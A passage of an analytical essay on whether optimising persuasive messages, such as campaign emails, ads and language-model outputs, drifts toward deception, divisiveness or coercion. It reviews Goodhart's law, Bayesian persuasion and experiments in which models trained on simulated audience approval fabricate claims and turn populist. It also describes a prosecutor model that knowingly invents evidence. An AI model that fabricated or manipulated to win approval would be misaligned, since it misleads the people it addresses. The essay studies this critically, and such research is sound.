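# Whether optimised persuasive messaging drifts toward divisive or deceptive content, and how constraints can be specified

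## What does it mean to optimise a message, and what counts as drift?

Optimised messaging means producing or choosing messages by repeatedly measuring how an audience responds and favouring whatever scores best. Political campaigns use it on fundraising emails, advertisers on ad text, and AI developers on language models that write both. Few people object to the practice itself, since learning what an audience responds to has always been a large part of persuasion. The dispute is over whether it moves messages toward falsehood, hostility between groups or coercion when nobody requests it. *Drift* is any increase that optimisation causes in the share or severity of such content, measured against the same system before optimisation began.

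### The loop and its forms

Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign ran such a process almost every day. *Email Testing* (Sutton, 2013) describes it, based on an interview with Toby Fallsgraff, the campaign's email director. About twenty writers produced drafts. For each mailing, the team chose four to six drafts and wrote three subject lines for each, which gave at least twelve versions of the appeal. The team sent the competing drafts to a random sample from each part of the mailing list, such as past donors and people who had never given. It then tested the best-performing draft's three subject lines against one another and sent that draft, with the winning subject line, to everyone else.

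In one subject-line test described by the marketing site Econsultancy, the best version would raise $2.5 million and the worst less than $500,000. The staff could not have picked the winners by judgement. They bet on which versions would win, and Amelia Showalter, the director of digital analytics, told Bloomberg Businessweek (2012) that they predicted badly enough to convince them to keep testing.

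The winners of one round also shaped the next. Oversized links and plain text kept beating attractive buttons, so the team, which had not set out to send ugly emails, looked for ways to make them even uglier and arrived at yellow highlighting. This example is harmless, but drift would happen in the same way. A property that no one requested would become more common because it scored well, and the writers would then push further in that direction. The process can also reverse. Mild swearing drew many clicks until the novelty wore off and the team had to test again, so one winning message is weak evidence of a lasting trend.

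The Obama emails went through A/B tests, the simplest form of the loop, in which the sender gives random groups of people different versions and compares the results. An adaptive test moves traffic toward the leading version while the test is still running, so that fewer people see the weaker ones. Facebook advertising comes close to this. An advertiser can load up to five variants of an ad's text, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform best (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

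Both kinds of test need a live audience. Best-of-n selection replaces the audience with a reward model trained to predict how people will respond. A language model writes n candidate messages, the reward model scores them, and the sender uses the highest-scoring one and discards the rest unread.

Fine-tuning changes the writer itself. Jiang and colleagues, who work at Meta, built an ad-writing model called AdLlama this way. They collected pairs of past ads that differed only in their text, marked the one with more clicks per view as the better, and trained a reward model on the pairs. Then they applied reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries outputs and the training adjusts it toward those with higher reward. The quantity that the training tried to raise was

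reward − β × (departure from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

where β and α set how heavily the two deductions weigh. The deduction for length was there because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long, which is again a side effect that nobody had asked for. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those who had a model trained only to imitate a curated set of ads. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a plainer method with no reward model. A language model wrote two versions of a message, a simulated audience (another language model playing twenty different characters) chose between them, and the researchers retrained the writer on the majority's choice.

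Selection and training differ in their lasting effects. If a campaign stops testing, its writers can return to their old habits, but a fine-tuned model still applies what it learned to later messages, including those that nobody measures.

### What gets measured

Every form of the loop needs a number to raise, usually a proxy, which is a measurable substitute for what the sender wants. Measures of attention, such as opens, clicks or shares, are the easiest to collect. Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases, which they acknowledge are the true goal of most such advertising, are too rare to give a steady signal. Donations are closer to what a campaign wants, and a list of tens of millions of addresses yields enough of them to compare drafts. Votes are harder to use because ballots are secret and each election happens only once, so experimenters have to use stated intentions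 or, as El and Zou did, simulated voters who choose between two speeches.

A message can also be optimised for belief change. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) defines this as μ_T − μ_0, where μ_0 is the listener's initial confidence in the sender's preferred conclusion and μ_T is their confidence after the last message. In the main experiment, one language model plays the prosecutor in a historical trial from London's Old Bailey, and another plays a juror whose initial probability of convicting is 0.5, or 0.1 for a stubborn juror. The prosecutor has three turns, and nearly all of its reward is the change in the juror's probability of convicting.

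A proxy can rise while something the sender or the audience cares about gets worse. The Obama campaign's data showed no penalty for sending more email, though Fallsgraff admitted that the volume irritated people. MediaPost reported that he later told a conference the campaign had let its supporters design the programme. But the supporters had supplied only clicks and money, and a donation made after reading an alarming email doesn't show that the donor thought the alarm was fair.

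None of these measures records whether a message was true. In an early warning about this gap, *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) argued that training for persuasion is much easier to scale up than training for correct explanation. A developer can train for persuasion by asking paid raters whether the model persuaded them, whereas training for correct explanation requires someone who knows the field to check the answers. Barnes estimated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations with raters at $20 an hour. This matters even if no one wants a manipulative system, because a developer who trains on naive customer feedback will tend to get a system that tells customers what they want to hear.

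Barnes thought, however, that people probably overrate the effects of existing social-media persuasion. She also noted that asking people what they think straight after a conversation is a poor signal, since the effect may fade and they may not believe what they profess. The costs have also changed since 2021. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, cite evidence that language models' judgements of persuasiveness correlate fairly well with people's, which would make ratings cheaper still. Language models have also made it cheaper to check accuracy, at least where there is a source to check against. The argument establishes an incentive, but not that drift will follow. Cheap feedback on persuasion would do little harm if accurate messages were reliably the most persuasive.

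### Deceptive, divisive and coercive content

Deceptive content leads its audience to a false belief, by false statement or misleading selection, whether or not its producer knows that the belief is false. Jones and Bergen use the word in a similarly broad way for AI systems, partly because philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. The price of the broad definition is that it takes in honest mistakes. *Knowing deception* is the narrower case in which the producer can recognise the claim as unsupported and makes it anyway. Wei and colleagues probe for it by taking a claim that their prosecutor model invented and asking the same model, outside the argument, whether the claim is true. In an 1804 murder case that arose from a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the invented claim was that no one had reported a phantom on the night of the killing.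 (They keep the word "deception" for the knowing case and call the other hallucination.)

False claims can also be divided into fabrications, which have no basis in the writer's source material, and misrepresentations, which distort something in it. El and Zou reproduce examples of both. An advertisement for a watch case fabricates a detail by calling the case silicone, a material that doesn't appear in the product description. A post about a bombing in Quetta slightly misrepresents the death toll, giving it as 80 when the figure in the news article was "at least 78".

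A message can also deceive without containing a false sentence. Suppose a candidate voted for a budget that closed one hospital and opened a larger one. "She voted to close every hospital in the county" is false, and anyone with the voting record can show it. "She voted to close a hospital" is true but misleading because it omits the new hospital, so a checker has to know the rest of the budget. "She is heartless" is an insult that no record could refute. A count that combines insults with falsehoods would be a poor measure of honesty. The misleading truth is the hardest of the three to score, and Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a clear line between selecting facts to support a case and manipulating the listener.

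Divisive content sets one social or political group against another, for example by blaming a county's troubles on newcomers. Calling a single candidate heartless does not meet this definition. Most divisive content is lawful, and the category is far wider than hate speech.

Coercive content applies pressure in place of reasons. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) describe verbal coercion as forceful and threatening tactics that compel a person against their will. They contrast it with manipulation, which is covert and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They also accept that real conversations mix legitimate and illegitimate means, as when a fitness coach cites sound health research but also shames the client about their body. Wei and colleagues define coercion more broadly. Their list of coercive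 strategies includes threats and impersonating an authority, but also "belief coercion", with examples as mild as "I urge you to update your belief", which many people would call nagging. A reported rise in coercion can therefore mean more threats or just more insistent wording, so the severity of the cases matters as much as their number.

Populist and negative rhetoric overlaps with all of this and is not by itself unethical. Voters may learn about a candidate's record from an opponent's attack on it. The complaint that powerful people have rigged the system against everyone else is sometimes correct, and a speaker who believes it has good reason to say so forcefully. The Obama campaign's most lucrative email subject line, "I will be outspent", played on alarm about a rival's money, but it was deceptive only if it gave donors a false picture of the race.

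El and Zou concede that populism can express genuine public sentiment, but they treat it as a mark of misalignment because it often oversimplifies, undermines trust in institutions without factual support and splits society into "us" and "them". They add that a model which adopts such language only because it wins approval is not acting in line with truthfulness. This is a fair criticism of the process, but it would apply equally to a model that became more polite to win approval, and it does not show that any particular speech was wrong. Their test flags charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", so it would flag a sincere reformer as readily as a demagogue. A rise in the score is good evidence that the tone has changed, but whether the speeches have become worse depends on whom they blame and whether the blame is deserved.

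### What evidence of drift requires

Evidence of drift has to include a baseline, which is how often the same writer or model produced divisive or deceptive content on comparable tasks before optimisation. A false advertisement that sold well is not enough, since people wrote false advertisements long before anyone could test them. In El and Zou's experiments, one model, Qwen3-8B, used populist language in 26.7% of its campaign speeches before retraining and 30.0% after retraining on simulated voters' choices. The drift is the difference of 3.3 percentage points, which El and Zou report as a relative rise of 12.5%. A baseline is harder to get for human campaigns. Emails in late October may be angrier than emails in June simply because the election is near, so a fair comparison needs messages from the same period by writers who did not see the test results.

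A result also counts as drift only if nothing in the request or the training examples tells the model to deceive. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) examines whether a model that learns benign persuasion goes on to persuade people of harmful things. It excludes deceptive arguments from its training data because including them would optimise directly for the behaviour in question. El and Zou went further and told their models to stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the news article. The same prompts asked for a speech "as compelling as possible" or a post that would get the most likes, so the models had to be both faithful and persuasive.

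Finally, the measure of content has to be independent of the reward. The AdLlama trial mainly measured clicks, views and the number of ads that advertisers made. It provides strong evidence that optimisation works, but it can't show whether the content drifted, because an extra click counts the same whether clearer writing or exaggeration produced it.

When language models serve as both audience and auditor, the degree of independence between the two roles varies. El and Zou used GPT-4o-mini as the audience and a different OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to look for violations. On populism, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human labels for 18 of 20 sampled speeches. Wei and colleagues used a single model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both as the juror and as the auditor of the prosecutor's tactics. The auditor might therefore miss a fabrication plausible enough to sway the juror, and the audit would undercount the most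 effective fabrications. The fixed list of evidence in each trial reduces this risk because it provides a standard for fabrication that does not depend on how convincing a claim sounds.

Drift also differs from deception that somebody ordered. Jones and Bergen distinguish misuse, where a person sets out to do harm with an AI tool, from misalignment, where the harm comes about without the user intending it. A consultant who asks a model for a false story about an opponent is misusing it, whereas a campaign's winning emails may grow less accurate month by month without anyone deciding to mislead. In practice the cases can merge. A manager may notice that the email that won this week's test rests on a false claim nobody asked for, and send it anyway because it won. An observer could not tell this from plain dishonesty by reading the finished email, and would also need the drafts, the test results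 and the instructions to the writers. During the 2012 race, Obama's staff would not answer any questions about their emails, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

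## Why might a message system become deceptive or divisive when nobody asks it to?

A campaign can end up sending false or hostile messages even if everyone on its staff would rather send honest ones. This can happen because the system's reward depends only on how the audience responds, not on how the message produced that response. Some improper methods, such as inventing a fact or blaming an unpopular group, increase the response. A process that keeps the highest-scoring messages will therefore keep improper ones more often than random selection would.

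The belief-change objective, μ_T − μ_0, is final confidence minus initial confidence, so it does not measure honesty. If one speech moves a juror from 0.5 to 0.8 by explaining the evidence well and another does so by inventing a witness, both score 0.3. Wei and colleagues therefore have to define aligned persuasion with a separate condition, that an alignment score L stays at or above a chosen level L₀. Training on outcomes alone omits this condition. Their prosecutor's reward was mostly for outcomes, and the small remainder was only for correct formatting.

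Improper means might not raise the response for a given audience, so this has to be tested. In Wei and colleagues' data, fabrication was associated with larger shifts in belief, but so was plain logical argument. They conclude that rewarding only the outcome lets training favour whichever effective behaviour is easiest to find. The argument also assumes that some drafts are improper, because selection can't favour something that no writer produces. Language models produce such drafts without being asked, since they sometimes make false claims by mistake.

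### Twelve drafts and one fabrication

A small calculation shows how quickly selection can favour deceptive drafts. Suppose a language model writes twelve drafts of a fundraising email, a reward model scores them, and the campaign sends the highest-scoring one. Two per cent of the language model's drafts contain a fabrication. Honest drafts have normally distributed scores, and fabricated drafts have the same distribution shifted up by one standard deviation, so a typical fabricated draft outscores about 84% of honest ones.

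About 78% of batches will contain no fabrication at all. When a batch does contain one fabricated draft and eleven honest ones, the fabricated draft wins 31% of the time, compared with 8% if it had no advantage. Over all batches, the share of winners that contain a fabrication is

n × p × ∫ φ(x − d) × [(1 − p)Φ(x) + pΦ(x − d)]^(n − 1) dx

where n is the number of drafts, p is the share of drafts with a fabrication, d is their score advantage in standard deviations, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The term φ(x − d) gives the density of fabricated drafts at the score x, and the square bracket gives the chance that any one of the other drafts scores lower than x. With n = 12, p = 0.02 and d = 1, the answer is 7.1%.

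Suppose the campaign retrains the model on its winners, so that 7.1% of the next round's drafts contain a fabrication. With p = 0.071, the formula gives 23%, and another round gives 57%.

| Average score of fabricated drafts | Starting share | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation higher | 2% | 7.1% | 23% | 57% |
| Same as honest drafts | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
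| One standard deviation lower | 2% | 0.3% | 0.04% | under 0.01% |

In the middle row, fabrication makes no difference to the score, so each of the twelve drafts is equally likely to win, and fabrication is as common among the winners as among all drafts. In the bottom row, fabrication lowers the score, so the same procedure removes it. Optimisation therefore has no built-in tendency toward dishonesty, and its effect depends on the sign and size of d.

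The drift in the top row would also be hard to spot early on. After one round, thirteen of every fourteen winning emails are still honest, so a manager who reads a handful will probably notice nothing. The drift is faster when there are more drafts to choose from. In the first round, the share of dishonest winning emails rises from 2% to 3% with two drafts and to 15% with a hundred.

These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that the retrained model reproduces the traits of the winning messages exactly and that the advantage stays the same from round to round. Mild swearing stopped working for the Obama team once the novelty had gone, which suggests that the second assumption will often be wrong. People who have read many alarming emails may similarly start to discount them.

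### Goodhart's law and omitted values

The calculation is a special case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Across a campaign's ordinary emails, donations may be a reasonable guide to how well each email makes the case. They are a less reliable guide for the email that raises the most, because it succeeded partly by making a good case and partly through whatever else brings in money. The harder the campaign selects for donations, the more those other factors can count.

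How much damage this does depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how often the gap is extremely large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the gap follows a normal distribution, the correlation between measure and goal fades only very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If extreme gaps are more common, as in a power-law distribution, the correlation can turn negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the two outcomes as a weak regime, in which further optimisation becomes useless, and a strong regime, in which it worsens results on the real goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the earlier assumption that the gap is independent of the goal and still found over-optimisation in an example with a heavy-tailed gap.

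*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* calculates that when the gap between measure and goal has a heavy tail, even a correlation of 0.99 between the two does not justify selecting fewer than the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. A campaign that sends the best of twelve drafts is already selecting the top 8%. Whether the gap has a heavy tail in persuasive messaging is an open question, but it plausibly does, because the facts limit how alarming an accurate email can be and do not limit an invented one.

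*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a theoretical model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes draw on limited resources, so beyond some point, raising one means lowering another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to score higher on its objective, so it would not yet have finished.

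Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that none of them can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system shifts resources toward them. The total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start. Anyone who judged the system by its early results would have thought the objective was good.

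Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that driving an attribute to its minimum need not be harmful. An unlimited loss is certain only under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly the case when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the last relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low. In the numerical example above, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, so the loss is modest.

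If accuracy is the unmentioned attribute, the theorem gives a reason for concern but doesn't predict when accuracy will suffer. It describes the result of optimising without limit, whereas a real campaign stops after a few months. It also depends on a trade-off that may not exist at the start. A team with rambling, badly laid-out emails can increase donations a great deal without changing any facts. The incentive to sacrifice accuracy comes later, when the easy improvements have run out, or sooner if inventing a claim takes less effort than finding a good true one.

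### What a rational audience allows

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can influence a fully rational audience, on average and to the sender's advantage, without lying. An email asking for donations can therefore benefit its sender even when readers know what the sender wants and can discount the message accordingly.

"Bayesian Persuasion" uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

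The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% of defendants with a perfect one. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge correctly reasons that an implicated defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty, and she convicts all 60. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers.) She makes the right decision in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The investigation therefore benefits only the prosecutor, even though the judge never holds a false belief.

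Bayes's rule requires the judge's beliefs after the investigation to average out to her belief before it. In the example, her belief ends at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%, which averages 0.3. The prosecutor gains only because her decision flips at a threshold. If his payoff rose in a straight line with her belief, he would gain nothing from any investigation.

The objective μ_T − μ_0 rises linearly with the listener's confidence, so its average is zero whatever the sender does, provided the listener is rational, starts from accurate odds and knows how the sender behaves. Lying does not help, because such a listener allows for it. If training raises the average shift in belief, at least one of those assumptions must be false. This may happen without any deception if the listener starts from inaccurate odds. Wei and colleagues' stubborn juror starts at 0.1 in every trial,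 and sound evidence should move such a juror upward when the case is strong. But the listener may also be misjudging how the sender selects or invents claims, and the training reward is the same in both cases.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result also assumes that the sender cannot distort or conceal what he finds. Kamenica (2019) defends this assumption case by case in his literature review, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*. The US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused. A school can commit itself to coarse grades because employers know its grading policy. Reputation can sometimes hold a sender to his commitment if he faces many audiences in succession.

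The assumption fits a campaign email poorly, because the recipient does not know that the email beat eleven others or which facts the writers left out. True statements become deceptive when the audience misunderstands how the sender selected them. If the judge wrongly believed that the prosecutor's tests never implicated an innocent person, she would be certain of guilt in all 60 cases and wrong in half of them, even though every report she read was true.

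Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, apply the theory to AI. They present it as a way for models to influence people through what they choose to reveal, without deception, and they used reinforcement learning to train a small model to do this. The reward is the sender's payoff minus the payoff the sender would have expected without communicating. Like the belief-change objective, this formula has no term for accuracy. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor is honest because the rules of their theoretical model forbid him to lie, but a language model that can write any sentence is under no such rule unless the developer supplies one.

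### Competition between senders

Competition can push even a sender who values honesty to exaggerate. Suppose that two firms each sell similar watch cases to 100 customers a week. If only one exaggerates, it takes ten customers from the other. If both exaggerate, each is back to 100, but 200 people a week buy on the strength of a false description. Whatever its rival does, each firm gets ten more customers by exaggerating than by being honest, so neither can stop alone without losing business.

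El and Zou argue for regulation because the public usually suffers the harm from deceptive sales pitches and disinformation, while the organisation that sends them keeps the sales or votes and answers for the harm only if a court finds it liable. Economists call this a market failure, and El and Zou expect it to produce a race to the bottom. Their experiments test only part of this argument, because the messages that competed for approval during training were drafts by the same model. The results show how selection by an audience changes a model's writing, but not how two firms would respond to each other over time or whether one of them would decide to advertise its honesty.

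An older, more optimistic view is that competition leads each side to expose what the other would like to hide. Economists have examined this view mainly for senders who can stay silent but cannot lie. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may learn everything relevant even without competition. The usual reasoning is that such a person treats silence as a bad sign, so the sender gains nothing by hiding a fact. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, though it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

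Later models are mostly favourable to competition, with qualifications. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that its effect on how much senders reveal is ambiguous in general. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) reports a more favourable result for senders with a very wide choice of investigations, but requires each message to be verifiable. In the model of *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender discloses more as the number of rivals grows, and disclosure becomes complete in the limit. Wu and Ye's paper, also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, adds some laboratory support, as two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did.

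These results don't contradict El and Zou, because they assume that senders can't make things up, which is the behaviour El and Zou worry about. Competition tends to bring out more true information when senders can only reveal or withhold it, but it rewards invention when they can also make things up and the audience can't tell. Whether competition helps or harms therefore depends largely on how easily the audience can check what it reads.

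### When drift should not occur

The argument for drift fails if improper messages don't score better than proper ones. Checking by the audience can remove their advantage, but only if the results affect the score. A customer who receives a "silicone" watch case can see what it is made of and send it back. If the seller scores its advertisements by sales minus returns, fabricated drafts will lose their advantage and may start to score below honest ones, as in the bottom row of the table. But if the seller scores them by sales on the day, the returns arrive too late to count. The problem is especially bad in elections, since a voter who learns the truth in December cannot take back a vote cast in November.

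A sender who will meet the same audience again risks losing its support by deceiving it. Let g be the extra gain from a fabrication, q the chance that the audience discovers it, and V the value of the future support the sender would then lose. Fabrication is worthwhile only if g is greater than q × V. Suppose an email would bring in an extra $50,000 but has a 10% chance of an exposure that would cost $1 million in later donations. The expected loss is $100,000, which exceeds the gain, so a prudent campaign would not send it. The threat of a fine or lawsuit deters fabrication in the same way, by adding to V. El and Zou point to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive sales practices in the United States. A campaign in its final week has little future support to protect, so V may be close to zero.

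However, a procedure that picks the email with the most donations compares only g, so it would choose the $50,000 fabrication every time. Reputation and law restrain the people who run the procedure, but this affects which emails are sent only if those people read the winning emails first or include the expected losses in the score. Reading them is difficult when an automated system sends thousands of variants a day.

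Good honest arguments also limit drift if they are common enough. Suppose that 2% of the drafts in the earlier calculation still contain a fabrication, but 10% contain an unusually strong honest argument that scores just as well. The fabricated share of winners rises to 6% in the first round. Because the two kinds of draft score equally, there are always five strong honest winners for each fabricated one, and the fabricated share eventually levels off near 17% instead of approaching 100%. If the honest arguments scored even slightly higher, they would eventually replace the fabrications. One of El and Zou's models, Llama-3.1-8B, may be an example. After one form of training, its social media posts won more approval from the simulated audience, yet the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

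The sender can also keep changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can steer the machine toward steady improvement by regularly rewriting its objective to include the attributes that currently matter most. For this to work, the machine must not waste resources, and it must move slowly compared with the time the person takes to react. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off immediately. A campaign that tests messages every day but reviews its goals twice a year would not meet the speed requirement.

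Most of these protections work better against falsehood than against division. An email that blames newcomers for a county's troubles may contain nothing a fact-checker could refute, so the sender need not fear exposure, and supporters who enjoyed it have no reason to punish the sender next time. The people harmed are the newcomers, who are probably not on the mailing list.

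## What happens when language models are trained on the approval of simulated audiences?

To test whether rewarding approval makes messages less honest, researchers measure how often a language model misleads before and after retraining it on an audience's approval. Other language models usually simulate the audience, because collecting approval from thousands of real people is slow and expensive.

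In the two most detailed experiments, training mostly increased false, populist or coercive content, even though the prompts asked for honesty. The increases ranged from a message or two in a thousand to a sixfold rise in invented claims. In one case, false content became rarer.

### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon listings for electronics, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items each for training and testing. The simulated audience had twenty characters, drawn from a collection of short biographies. Some are from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The characters commented on each pair of messages before choosing one.

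The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to reproduce the version of a pitch that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning it wrote beforehand. The second, text feedback, also trained the model to predict each audience member's comments, which, unlike votes, can identify which part of a pitch worked.

The simulated audience then compared messages from the trained and untrained models, and GPT-4o checked for violations. A win rate of 50% in the table would mean training made no difference to approval. The last column gives populism for speeches and encouragement of unsafe or illegal behaviour for posts.

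| Task | Model and method | Win rate over untrained model | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation | Populism or unsafe encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | – |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | – |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
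| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
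| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The most dramatic result is that the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, which El and Zou report as an increase of 188.6%. That is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 before training to about 49 afterwards. The number of Llama's posts containing disinformation fell from about 80 to about 57.

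The abstract pairs some of these figures wrongly, and El and Zou left it unchanged for the listing at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It gives a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, for which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, and the 14.0% comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, for which disinformation rose by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%. The abstract instead pairs that gain with increases of 22.3% and 12.5%, which come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, where the gain in votes was only 2.4%. The social media figures are paired correctly. The sales and vote gains are percentage points above 50 in head-to-head comparisons, so a 6.3% increase means winning 56.3% of them.

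Pairing gains and harms correctly makes the trade-off look less consistent. Rejection fine-tuning gave Qwen almost no advantage in sales, yet its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Llama gained most in sales from the same method, but its misrepresentation rate rose much less. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each case covers one model on one measure, so it has at most three data points (the untrained model and two trained versions). The table supports the claim that training on approval often increases improper content, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the improper content won the approval.

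The measures are also narrow. GPT-4o counted a post or speech as disinformation if it introduced any number that was not in the source. An invented quotation would pass this test, and a model could improve its score just by using fewer numbers. That might explain Llama's improvement, though El and Zou did not check.

### A second audience

El and Zou repeated the experiments with audience members defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won approval in all three tasks, but the side effects were less consistent. In all four combinations of model and method, misrepresentation in sales rose by 6% to 47% in relative terms, and populism rose by 14% to 25%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by an average of 5.7%. Disinformation in posts rose only for Qwen with text feedback.

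The repeat also gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. El and Zou's error margins come from running GPT-4o's checks three times, so they measure the judge's consistency but not the variation from writing new messages or retraining the model. The untrained models were the same in both sets of experiments, yet the disinformation rate in untrained Qwen's posts was 1.66% in the first set and 2.70% in the second. Populist language appeared in 23.0% of untrained Llama's speeches in the first set and 20.9% in the second, a difference larger than the increase from training Llama in the first set.

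Even so, the evidence on populism is fairly convincing, because the rate rose in all eight comparisons. All four trained versions of Llama used populist language in 23.9% to 25.0% of their speeches, above both untrained rates. The evidence on disinformation in Qwen's posts is also partly convincing, because text feedback raised the rate to 4.79% with both audiences, a large increase from either starting point. The smaller changes, such as five or six extra misleading pitches per thousand, could easily be due to chance.

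### What the simulated customers could know

The simulated customers had no way to check a claim. They were told that they had found two products in an online shop and would buy one, but both pitches described the same product. If only one pitch mentioned soft silicone, a customer had good reason to think that only one product was made of it. The invented detail therefore looked like a real advantage, and no customer received the product and could discover that the claim was false. The simulated voters couldn't check claims either, and they were told that two candidates were running when both speeches were for the same person.

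El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications, which might reduce the drift. They also argue that simulated customers will become more realistic if people start letting AI assistants shop for them, because the customer will then be a language model. This argument is reasonable for automated shopping but does not apply to voters.

Simulated audiences may also respond to different things than human audiences do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares language models' judgements of persuasive arguments with records of whether those arguments changed people's minds. Every model agreed only slightly with the human outcomes. The models gave more weight to signs of credibility and topic overlap than people did, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. This seems to conflict with the more favourable evidence Jones and Bergen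 cite. If the paper is right, simulated audiences probably reward an invented statistic too much and an angry speech too little, so these experiments could overstate the drift toward fabrication and understate the drift toward divisive content.

El and Zou ran one test on people. They recruited 40 participants online, 38 of whom passed the attention checks, and showed them pairs of descriptions for 49 products. One description in each pair came from untrained Llama and the other from Llama trained with text feedback. In 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), participants said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy the product. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

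The gain in persuasiveness therefore seems to carry over to people, at least for product descriptions, but the test does not show that deception caused it. GPT-4o had flagged only 2.60% of this model's pitches as misleading, compared with 2.28% for the untrained model. At the 2.60% rate, one or two of the 49 descriptions would be misleading, accounting for about 24 of the 925 choices. Even if people chose the trained model's description all 24 times because of a false claim, that would add only about 12 choices to the 462 or so expected by chance. The model actually got 57 or 58 extra. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the misleading pitches, most of the preference came from something else, such as clearer or livelier writing.

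The statistical significance is also weaker than it looks, because El and Zou treated the 925 choices as independent when they came from 38 people judging the same 49 pairs. Nobody tested the speeches or posts on people, although those tasks produced most of the disinformation.

### A prosecutor rewarded for changing beliefs
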